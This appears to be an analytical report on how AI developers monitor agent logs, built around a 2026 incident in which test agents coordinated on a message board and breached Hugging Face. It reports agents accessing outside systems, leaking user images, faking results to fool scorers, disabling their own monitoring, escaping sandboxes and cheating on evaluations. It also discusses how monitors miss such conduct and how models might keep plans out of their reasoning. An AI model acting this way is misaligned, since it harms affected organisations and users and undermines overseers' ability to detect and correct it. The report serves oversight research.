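The agents often described what they were doing in plain language. One that found the message board and declined to join in wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking." Anyone who opened that log at the time would have seen a clear warning, and a modest random audit might have found a similar one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 4%, and a random sample of 100 agents' logs would have had a 98% chance of including at least one from the board (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰).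 On the first evening, when just over 50 agents had joined, the chance would have been about 15%.

Many of these trajectories ran to millions of tokens, so opening the right log would not have been enough. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Wijk and colleagues analysed 1,300 trajectories, which would take one person 65,000 hours to read at a million tokens each. They relied on AI models to search the text, using about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, or roughly $300 per trajectory. The models made errors that the researchers took some time to catch, and probably others that they never caught.

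How investigators search a log also affects what they find. OpenAI first gave the three researchers about 285 trajectories, chosen by searching for signs of steps in the break-in. It later searched for every trajectory that mentioned the message board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300. The first search missed most of the agents involved because it looked only for signs of the break-in and didn't cover the message board where the agents had met.

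Most trajectories in the logs were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers had to estimate when they happened. At least 96 trajectories, about 7%, contained results that agents had faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators, but faked results make the logs less reliable either way. A developer should therefore keep a second record, such as the network's own traffic log, on a system that agents cannot reach, and compare the two.

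### Searching 50 petabytes

The Hugging Face investigation raised the question of what else OpenAI's agents had done. In September, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework. On 25 September OpenAI said that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It declined to say when the agents had posted them or whether they showed real people, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). By the next day OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of agent activity that affected them, according to a company figure reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026). *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson,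 2026) explained that OpenAI sends a notice whenever it finds a possible weakness that the organisation should look into, so a notice does not mean that agents had broken in or taken anything private.

OpenAI is working back through its records month by month to find cases in which agents accessed and changed websites, or used passwords and other credentials. AI models do most of the reading. *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the company and the *Guardian*, gives the size of the records as 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes). OpenAI calculated that if all of it were plain English, one person would need about 66 million years to read it without a break.

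OpenAI expected the search to take months, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters. A 90-day search at $500,000 a day would cost $45 million, or about $0.9 million for each of the 50 petabytes. The actual cost may be higher, because the company was already spending more than that each day and planned to add computing power. Storing the same data at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $1 million a month.

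Even $45 million is not enough to read this much data carefully. It comes to 90 cents per gigabyte, and a gigabyte of English text holds about 220 million tokens, so OpenAI would be spending less than half a cent per million tokens. Frontier models typically cost at least a hundred times as much. Some of the data may be images or duplicates, but OpenAI must still be using a cascade, in which cheap filters rule out most of the data. At the $300 per trajectory that Wijk and colleagues spent, $45 million would pay for close analysis of about 150,000 trajectories.

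Records of an incident can go unread for months. In June, agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI found this in its logs on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review. It was the sixth Australian government site the company had notified since the start of the month. On 16 October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered them until months after they happened. A 90-day search beginning in early October would end around the new year, so OpenAI was probably still searching its records in early December.

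### Tens of thousands of episodes

Far more cases are under examination than have been disclosed. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. These included message boards, hijacked websites, attempts to avoid monitors and escapes from sandboxes, which are isolated test environments. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who expected the total to grow.

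That figure includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Some came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Anthropic, for example, found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, but it had designed the tasks so that escaping was the only way to complete them. AI companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At 1.5%, a million such runs would produce 15,000 episodes, but that count would not measure how often a model tries to escape during ordinary work.

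If there are 30,000 episodes, reading each for 12 minutes would take 6,000 hours, or 100 hours each for 60 reviewers. The companies are large enough to manage that, but 12 minutes is only enough to sort an episode, and serious ones can take weeks to review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

### Signals, noise and hindsight

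In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States even though American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages. She distinguished between signals, which point to a particular danger, and noise, the mass of information that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. American officers had a translation within weeks. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and some officers took the request as a sign of Japanese thoroughness, though its meaning seemed obvious after the attack.

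Not all historians accept Wohlstetter's explanation. David Kahn, who wrote about codebreaking, objected that no intercepted message had revealed a plan to attack Pearl Harbor, so the failure was mainly in collecting intelligence. Wohlstetter's distinction is useful in OpenAI's case partly because Kahn's objection does not apply there. OpenAI had recorded the agents' messages and much of their reasoning, and some of these records described the attack while it was happening.

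The tests themselves made warning signs at OpenAI hard to recognize. ExploitGym is supposed to make agents look for security weaknesses, so an alert about agents scanning a network during that test has an obvious innocent explanation. A note asking for a missing file also looks harmless if a reviewer sees only one. But the responders on 27 June knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, and decided that this was acceptable.

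After the break-in, OpenAI knew which behaviour to look for, so it improved its monitor's recall for that behaviour and ran the monitor over millions of old trajectories. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and sent one another unauthorised messages during a training run that helped produce the model behind most of the attack. American analysts in 1941 could also reread their old intercepts, but a developer can search its whole archive each time it learns of a new kind of misbehaviour.

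Monitors also look better than they are when they are tested on incidents that were used to improve them. OpenAI says that its current system would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents described what they were doing. However, OpenAI had adjusted the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a new one. OpenAI also didn't say how many harmless trajectories the improved monitor would flag. A fairer test would use incidents that investigators found without the monitor and that nobody had used to adjust it.

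### Which failure mattered most

OpenAI may have reacted so late because it did not monitor some of the runs, people did not read the logs, staff did not recognise a warning, or they did not pass it on. The evidence is strongest for missing monitoring and an unrecognised warning.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it concedes that it did not run them on these tests. It had used them mainly on the coding agents its staff work with, and on many of its training runs. The gap was serious because ExploitGym deliberately ran capable models without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. But the gap can't be the whole explanation, because the company's security tools did cover these systems, and their alerts led people to the problem on 27 June and 5 July.

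The 27 June decision is the clearest case of an unrecognised warning. The tool worked, and the right people investigated and correctly identified what the agents were doing. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. The responders may have been checking whether an outsider had got in, which they could rule out once they knew the activity came from a test. Outside observers have mostly concentrated on this part of the incident. The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reflects that focus.

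There is less evidence about whether anyone passed the warnings on. The leaders of the July response evidently didn't understand something that two other groups at OpenAI could have explained to them. Erich Honecker, by contrast, received the Stasi's warnings in 1989 and paid little attention to them. However, "not apparent" could mean either that nobody told OpenAI's leaders about the message board, or that someone mentioned it in a report and they missed its importance. These failures need different remedies, and OpenAI was still reviewing its procedures when it published its findings. Its two accounts also differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. The technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, the wording quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), while the shorter post says "should have".

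The volume of unread logs probably mattered least before the break-in. OpenAI's staff could not have read them all, but they had already seen the most important facts. If they had stopped the tests on 27 June and asked how long agents had been exchanging messages, they could have found the answer by searching one server's records. The volume mattered much more after the break-in, when New South Wales had to wait until October to learn about something that had happened in June.

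### Who owns an alert, and how fast they must act

Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

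Under this rule, even if the notification and the investigation had each taken the full 30 minutes, responders would have paused the tests by 13:03 on 19 July, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets.

The rule might have changed nothing on 27 June, because the responders knew which test had set off the alert and could easily have treated that as proof of a false alarm. The rule therefore needs to count an alert as false only if the agent did not do what the monitor flagged. The test may explain the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't make that behaviour acceptable.

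Pausing costs money too, and most alerts are false. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real, *D* the cost of a pause and *H* the loss that a pause would prevent. Pausing is worthwhile if

*q* > *D* / *H*.

Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing and could prevent a loss of $45 million, which is what OpenAI's search would cost over 90 days. If a pause always prevents the loss, pausing is worthwhile when at least one alert in 900 is real. If it prevents the loss only one time in ten, the threshold rises to one in 90, or 1.1%, well below the 7.4% precision of the monitor in the running example. For alerts that could involve outside systems, responders should therefore pause first and investigate afterwards, even if they expect to find nothing. Applying the same rule to minor alerts would stop a lot of useful work and give staff a reason to switch the monitor off.

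Every alert also needs one named owner, who keeps it until it is resolved. The owner should be able to pause agents without asking anyone. But if an agent has crossed a security boundary, someone from another team should have to agree before the owner closes the case, because a security engineer might see a harmless test where an alignment researcher sees agents cooperating without permission.

Software can partly solve the problem of warnings not reaching the people who need them. Whenever someone opens a case, it should attach all earlier alerts and staff reports about the same server, model or test. On 5 July, this would have shown the June alert to the people deciding whether to resume testing. They would also have seen a report from the team that noticed the message board in May, if that team had filed one.

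The owner then has to decide how far to search the old logs. The developer in the running example might use rules like these.

| What reviewers confirm | Owner | Time limit | First search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent broke a rule inside its sandbox | Head of the review team | Decide by the end of the next working day | The rest of that agent's job, including subagents |
| Agents on separate tasks exchanged messages | Security engineer on call, with an alignment researcher | Pause within 30 minutes | Every trajectory that touched the same server |
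| An agent entered an outside system | Head of security, who tells the chief executive the same day | Pause at once; notify the other organisation within 48 hours | Every trajectory from the same model or with the same permissions |
| A kind of misbehaviour that the monitor had not recognised | Head of monitoring | Adjust the monitor within a week | A random sample of all old logs |

A random sample of the logs can show whether a full search is worth the cost. At OpenAI's rate, searching a random 1% of a 50-petabyte archive would cost about $450,000. If investigators found five incidents in that sample, they could expect about 500 in the whole archive, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 160 to 1,170. If any of these incidents could have harmed other organisations, the developer should search everything, starting with logs from agents that had internet access or live credentials. The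 affected organisations may have weaknesses that someone else could exploit before the developer notifies them.

The developer should also add what it learns on the first pass, such as which credentials each agent used, to the index of its logs. OpenAI's definition of suspicious behaviour changed between May and August, and it will change again. With the updated index, the next search can start with the few trajectories that match the new definition instead of going through all 50 petabytes again.

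## Testing whether the monitoring works

OpenAI's reasoning monitor raised no alarm when agents under test attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because the company wasn't running it on those tests. A lack of alarms may mean that agents are behaving well, but it may also mean that the monitor can't recognise what they are doing or isn't connected to them.

A monitor that finds misbehaviour can be just as hard to judge as one that finds none. If it finds 80 real cases in a month, those may be 80% of the total or 8%, so the developer needs evidence from outside the monitor to estimate how many it missed.

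### An inventory of what the monitor covers

The first step is to list every place where agents run, including staff coding tools, training runs, capability tests and experiments on researchers' own machines. For each one, the list should record whether the developer keeps the logs, which monitor reads them and who can switch that monitor off. It should also show whether the monitor has access to the agents' reasoning and subagents, or only to their commands.

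Whoever compiles the inventory should start from records that the monitoring team doesn't produce, such as computing bills or the list of credentials issued to agents, because the monitor's own records cover only what reached it. Suppose the bills show that agents ran 10.5 million trajectories in a month, but the monitor received only 10 million, or about 95%. If misbehaviour is as common in the missing 500,000 as elsewhere, they contain 50 bad cases, and the monitor's 800 catches are 76% of the new total of 1,050. If misbehaviour is ten times as common, they contain 500 bad cases, and the monitor caught only 53% of the 1,500 total.

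Outside researchers estimated in October 2026 that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Coverage can also shrink after the inventory is complete. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened parts of the company's monitoring during ordinary coding work. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison with the bills every month. A program can also send a harmless test phrase through every environment each day and warn the owner if the monitor doesn't flag it. This test shows whether the monitor is switched on, but not whether it recognises real misbehaviour.

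### Planting cases with known answers

The developer can test recognition by planting cases of misbehaviour among the ordinary logs and counting how many its monitor and reviewers find. With the miss rates assumed earlier, the monitor in the running example would flag about 80 of 100 planted cases, and reviewers would open 74 of those and recognise 52 as misbehaviour. Counting each stage separately shows where the programme loses cases, which a single overall score would hide. Each count gives only an estimate, so if the monitor flags 80 of 100, its true recall for cases of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

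Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the system had inserted a threat image.

The largest study of how well this works, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It also used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray. Screeners who caught more planted images did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher on the planted images went with almost 50% higher odds of finding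 the real item.

But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images. Someone who catches 90% of planted threats will therefore probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones. The planted images are better for comparing screeners, or for following a team over time, than for estimating how many threats get through. Even the link with covert tests is less certain than one large study suggests. An earlier comparison by other researchers found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

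Some planted images are too easy to spot because they look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Scores at the airport also rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or had learned to recognize the pictures. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell the good ones from the very good ones.

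The researchers measured this with reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill and not luck. If reliability is *r*₁ with a certain number of planted images, then with *k* times as many it is

*r*₂ = *kr*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁).

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, and twice as many would have raised reliability to about 0.82. By the last half-year, it took 189 images to reach 0.7. The researchers advise airports to replace more of the easy images once the average score nears 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling many results and using a large library of representative items.

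If the developer in the example planted cases at the airport's rate of 2.9%, its 10,000 monthly reads would include 290 planted cases. Reading them at 12 minutes each would take 58 of the 2,000 available hours. With 290 cases, the developer could estimate the team's detection rate to within about five percentage points. But each of the 13 reviewers would see only about 22 a month and would need more than four months to reach 93. The airport's figures may not carry over exactly to people reading logs, but a manager should be cautious about judging individual reviewers on one month's results.

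Planted cases can come from past incidents, from harmless logs with a few altered steps, or from a red team, a group that deliberately makes agents misbehave in a sealed environment. To check that planted cases look real, the developer can mix 50 of them with 50 confirmed real cases and ask people who haven't seen any of them to label each one real or planted. Guessing would give about 50 right answers. If people get 80 right, reviewers can probably spot the planted cases too, and the test needs more realistic ones.

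The greatest weakness of this method is that it tests only for misbehaviour somebody has thought to plant. Catching all 290 weakened tests does not show whether the monitoring would catch false reports of experimental results.

Buser and colleagues also warn airports not to replace covert tests with planted images. Covert tests can check bag searches and pat-downs as well as X-ray screening, and screeners who see threats only as planted images may relax once the system confirms that no image was planted. The equivalent for an AI developer is an unannounced drill. A red team has an agent do something in a sealed environment that should page the security staff, and measures how long they take to pause the agent. One senior responder should know about the drill in case a real emergency happens at the same time. The red team should also keep a list of everything it plants, so that nobody counts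 drills as real misbehaviour.

### Reading what the monitor let through

Random audits can find misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises that when an automated scanner reports only its detections, people should also sample the logs it did not flag. It is a joint guide by the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, and several other organisations.

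In the running example, the monitor let through 9,989,200 trajectories, of which 200 were bad. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 9,989,200 at random, they would probably find no bad ones. By the rule of three, that result would still allow for about 3,000 missed cases, so the monitor's recall could be as low as 800/3,800, or 21%. To rule out a recall below 50%, reviewers would need to read about 37,500 trajectories without finding a bad one, which would take almost four months of their time.

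Reviewers can learn more by reading cases that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 100,000 trajectories fall in that band and contain 150 of the 200 misses. If reviewers read 2,000 of them, they will find three misses on average, each representing 50 in the band. That gives an estimate of 150 misses and a recall of at most 84%. With only three misses found, the true number in the band could be from about 30 to 440. The estimate also leaves out misses with very low scores, so the developer should spread some of its reads over the rest of the logs.

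### Comparing two independent checks

A second check on the same logs can show roughly how much both checks missed. Suppose one finds 60 real cases, the other finds 50, and 30 cases are on both lists. The second check found 30 of the first one's 60, so it seems to catch about half of all cases. If its 50 finds are half of the total, there were about 100. Together the two checks found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80, so both missed about 20. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the number that each check finds and *m* for the number on both lists,

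estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the first catch, release it, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

With numbers this small, the estimate could be off by about 15 in either direction through chance alone. Mistaken findings can cause a larger error. If each list also contained ten harmless cases that were not on the other list, the estimate would be 70 × 60/30, or 140. Reviewers should confirm every case before anyone counts it.

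The formula assumes that the second check is no more likely to catch the cases the first one caught than any others. In practice, both checks will tend to catch the blatant cases and miss the subtle ones. In the invented example below, each check catches 90% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones.

| Kind of case | Real total | First check finds | Second check finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
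| Blatant | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 100 | 82 |

The estimated total is 100 × 100/82, or about 122. The checks found 118 different cases between them, so the developer would conclude that they missed about four, when they actually missed 82.

To see why, let *r* and *s* be the chances that the first and second checks catch a particular case. With *N* real cases, the formula gives about

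*N* × (average *r* × average *s*) / (average of *r* × *s*).

Here both averages are 0.5, and the average of the products is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so the estimate is 200 × 0.25/0.41, or about 122. If the same cases are easy for both checks, the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low.

The developer can reduce this error by estimating each kind of case separately. In the table, that gives the correct total of 100 for both kinds, although the estimate for subtle cases depends on a single shared find. No calculation can correct for cases that neither check can recognise. If the first example had also contained 60 such cases, the checks would still have found 60 and 50 cases with 30 in common, and the estimate would still have been 100 when the real total was 160.

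Checks that specialise in different problems produce the opposite error. If one mostly catches weakened tests and the other mostly catches false reports, they will catch few of the same problems, and the estimated total will be far too high.

It therefore helps to choose checks that use different evidence but can catch the same kinds of misbehaviour. One might use the agent's reasoning and the other the network's traffic log. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a third source, users' responses, in which reasoning models look for signs of misbehaviour. An angry reply about a deleted file is evidence of a problem even if the agent's account looks innocent. This works only where a user sees what the agent did, so it can't cover most of its intermediate steps.

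Two AI monitors are a weaker pair. A researcher who works on OpenAI's monitoring system said it checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. That adds some variety, but Dubois and colleagues warn that AI graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

### Why employee reports were a low bar

OpenAI also compared two checks when it stated that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported. Suppose the monitor found 60 real cases and employees reported ten, all among the 60. The estimated total would be 60 × 10/10 = 60, which would mean that the monitor missed nothing. But the two checks are not independent, because a monitor is likely to catch anything obvious enough for an employee to notice. Ten reports would also be a small sample, since a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still catch all ten about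 6% of the time.

In an online discussion of the results, one commenter called employee reports a low bar and asked how OpenAI tested its monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The commenter argued that without such tests, outsiders couldn't tell whether the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI had rarely or never seen were rare or just hard to detect.

The OpenAI researcher replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack. Current models reason openly and seem unable to control what they write in their reasoning, so he expected the monitor to catch them while they were still planning. He added that it was a high priority to test the monitor against deliberate attacks and against models trained to disguise their reasoning.

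This is a reasonable defence against a model that plots in plain language. It doesn't cover misbehaviour that the model doesn't consider wrong, since there would be no plot to find. It will also stop working if models learn to keep their plans out of their reasoning, which OpenAI's experiments on penalising "bad thoughts" showed could happen. By late October 2026, OpenAI's listed methods for evaluating the system included tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, which are much harder tests than employee reports.

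### Whether reviewers agree, and how late they read

All of these tests depend on people deciding correctly whether a case is real. The developer can check this by having two reviewers read the same cases separately. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the scanner's verdict and the researchers' expected result from reviewers, and using several reviewers for subjective judgements.

Simple percentages make agreement on rare misbehaviour look better than it is. Suppose each of two reviewers condemns five cases out of 100, and only two of those are the same. They agree on those two and on the 92 that neither condemned, so their agreement is 94%. Yet they disagree about six of the eight cases that worried either of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two reviewers, corrects for this:

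kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two people who each flagged 5% of cases at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). With an observed agreement of 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Low agreement between reviewers often means that the rules are unclear. The reviewers should discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the rule and try again with new cases. High agreement is only partly reassuring, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

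The developer should also measure the time from when an agent acts until a person reads about it. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the security alert, but 68 days after the first message on the agents' message board. Measuring from the alert would have left out nearly all of the delay.

Measurements of review delay need to include cases that nobody has read yet. If reviewers open seven of ten serious cases within an hour and the other three are still waiting after 30 days, the average delay for completed reviews is under an hour. The developer should record the delay for the three unread cases as at least 30 days, and report the delay for the slowest tenth of cases alongside the median.

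### How CAISI used AI to read test transcripts

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI built a tool that uses AI models to search its old test transcripts for cheating. CAISI found agents that looked up answers online, switched off checks in coding tasks, or crashed a server when they were supposed to exploit a particular weakness in it. Successes that depended on cheating appeared in 4.8% of transcripts on one set of hacking tasks and 0.3% on another. On a coding benchmark, the figures were 0.1% and 0.2% for two kinds of cheating. These are all lower bounds, because the tool may have missed some cases.

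CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may not catch behaviour this infrequent. A person who read 50 random logs would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one case at the 4.8% rate, but only a 14% chance at 0.3%.

CAISI started with deliberately "overzealous" AI reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff then read what the reviewers had flagged and narrowed the rules. Starting broad makes sense because people can dismiss false alarms but can't review cases the tool never showed them. The AI reviewers cited message numbers so that a person could check each finding, and CAISI stored the human verdicts to test later versions of the tool.

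It also used several AI reviewers and examined the cases where they disagreed, which showed where the rules were unclear. The reviewers became more reliable when they knew the intended solution and whether the agent had succeeded. Clearer instructions to the agents being tested also reduced false alarms.

In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI says it contributed several of these lessons to the joint guide, whose examples use the open-source tool Inspect Scout. In one example, Dubois and colleagues wanted to find agents that had refused to attempt a task. They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but models refused in many other ways, so they switched to an AI scanner. The scanner sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it. Dubois and colleagues advise testing the whole setup again whenever the model behind the scanner changes.

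A developer can copy most of these methods, but it will seldom have intended solutions like those CAISI had for its benchmark tasks. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a fault, for example, may not know what the right fix looks like. Monitors of ordinary work will therefore probably make more mistakes than CAISI's reviewers did.

### What to measure each month

| Measure | What a bad value looks like |
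|---|---|
| Coverage: trajectories the monitor received as a share of those in the computing bills | The share falls, or nobody can supply the total from the bills |
| Planted cases that the monitor flags | Well below the recall the developer reports; or close to 100% for months, which suggests that the cases are too easy |
| Flagged planted cases that reviewers recognise | Reviewers miss many that they opened |
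| Real cases found just below the threshold | Several in a small sample |
| Estimated cases that two checks both missed | A large share of the total; or almost none when both checks use the same evidence |
| Agreement between reviewers | A kappa near 0, even if simple agreement is above 90% |
| Time from event to reading | The slowest tenth take longer than an agent needs to do serious damage, or the figures leave out unread cases |

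## Whether AI reviewers remove the limit, and how far the secret police comparison holds

Every method described so far rations people's reading time. Rationing may soon be unnecessary, because AI models can read every log and their prices keep falling. If so, AI developers face only a temporary shortage of reading time and have little to learn from secret police forces that depended on human readers.

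### The case that the limit is temporary

In *Agentic Monitoring*, Congdon (2026) argues that AI agents are better suited than people to monitoring large software systems. They work around the clock, and if computing is cheap they can investigate every suspicious line in a log, including lines below what he calls the "human attention cutline". In his prototype, one agent reads a program's code and proposes what to monitor, ordinary software carries out the plan, and another agent investigates the results and can call in a person. He reports that it detected faults in systems he did not understand at all, but he gives no error rates. His argument also applies to agents' logs, although an agent, unlike a faulty server, might try to hide what it is doing.

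Anthropic has already searched agents' logs for misconduct on a very large scale. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic went back through transcripts of its own hacking tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, and described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. People spending 12 minutes on each would have needed 1.84 million hours. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

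### What it would cost to read everything

In the running example, each trajectory is 200 kilobytes, or about 44,000 tokens, so a month's 10 million trajectories total 440 billion tokens. The rough cost estimate here assumes that a monitor reads each trajectory once and writes 500 tokens about it. Prices vary widely, but the estimate uses $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written for a small model, $5 and $25 for a strong one, and $50 an hour for human reviewers.

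| Who reads the 10 million trajectories | Cost per trajectory | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| A small model reads all of them | $0.005 | $46,000 |
| A small model reads all of them and a strong one rereads 1% | $0.007 | $69,000 |
| A strong model reads all of them | $0.23 | $2.3 million |
| People spend 12 minutes on each | $10 | $100 million |
| AI models analyse each one closely | $13 | $130 million |

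The last row is an estimate based on the Hugging Face investigation, in which Wijk and colleagues spent about $300 per trajectory. If those trajectories averaged a million tokens, analyzing 44,000 tokens in the same depth would cost about $13. A single reading is far cheaper than that kind of investigation. Still, even the small model covers the whole log, while a person with 12 minutes gets through less than a tenth of it. The developer could screen everything with the two-model arrangement for less than the $104,000 a month it would pay its 13 reviewers.

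These costs may fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. If the price of monitoring fell as fast, a year from now a strong model could read all 10 million trajectories for about $180,000 a month.

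Other estimates of how fast prices fall differ greatly. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the latest year's fall at about 30-fold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses posted prices for 3,208 models and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell much more slowly, by about half each year. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and use more tokens. A monitor that reasons at length about every log would have the same problem. Even Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

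The developer in the example can already afford to have a model read every log, so it doesn't need to settle this dispute. A faster decline would mainly let it use stronger models or have them read each log more carefully.

### Output grows as reading gets cheaper

Cheaper AI also leads people to use more of it. CatalystNeuro expects total spending to rise as prices fall, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

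Suppose a company's spending on agents grows *s*-fold while the price of a token falls *p*-fold. Its agents then produce *sp* times as much text. Each token costs 1/*p* as much to read, so the total cost of reading grows by

*sp* × 1/*p* = *s*.

Monitoring therefore takes the same share of the company's spending however much the agents write. With *s* at 4 and *p* at 13, the agents produce 52 times as much text, but reading it all costs only four times as much. The real increase in text would probably be smaller, since companies tend to move their agents to newer and more expensive models. But monitoring's share stays the same as long as the prices of agents and monitors fall together, so growth in output is a weak objection to machine reading.

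The secret police comparison is a much stronger objection to relying on people at the end of the process. If the number of trajectories grew 52-fold and nothing else changed, the monitor's 10,800 alerts a month would become about 560,000. Reviewing those would take about 700 people, each reading for 160 hours a month.

### People still have to judge the alerts

A second AI model can examine the alerts, as Claude did with Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts. But even a perfect second model would leave people with more cases than they could review. Misbehaviour grows with volume too, so about 41,600 of the 560,000 alerts would be real, about four times the 10,000 cases a month that the developer's 13 reviewers can examine.

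People would have to set rules for kinds of cases instead of deciding each case separately. The 41,600 cases might fall into 50 kinds, and a reviewer could choose a response to each kind, such as undoing the change whenever an agent has weakened a test. People would look individually only at the most serious cases and those that fit no known kind. This is a plausible way to work, and it would use reviewers' time much better than reading thousands of similar logs. But a mistake in one rule would affect every case the rule covers.

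People would also have to check the alerts that the second model dismissed. The number they must reread to estimate its error rate doesn't depend on how many it dismissed, which helps at high volume. But if reviewers reread 1,000 of 520,000 dismissed alerts and found no mistakes, by the rule of three up to 0.3% of the dismissals, or about 1,560, could still be wrong. The sample could show that the model was generally competent, but it couldn't rule out a few disastrous mistakes.

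AI reviewers can also miss an incident because they never receive the log, as happened at Anthropic. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, which it had selected with an AI-driven search for tests where Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, including the fourth incident, and staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR. A wider search found all four incidents again, but Anthropic already knew about them, so the result is little evidence of what Claude would miss as a reviewer.

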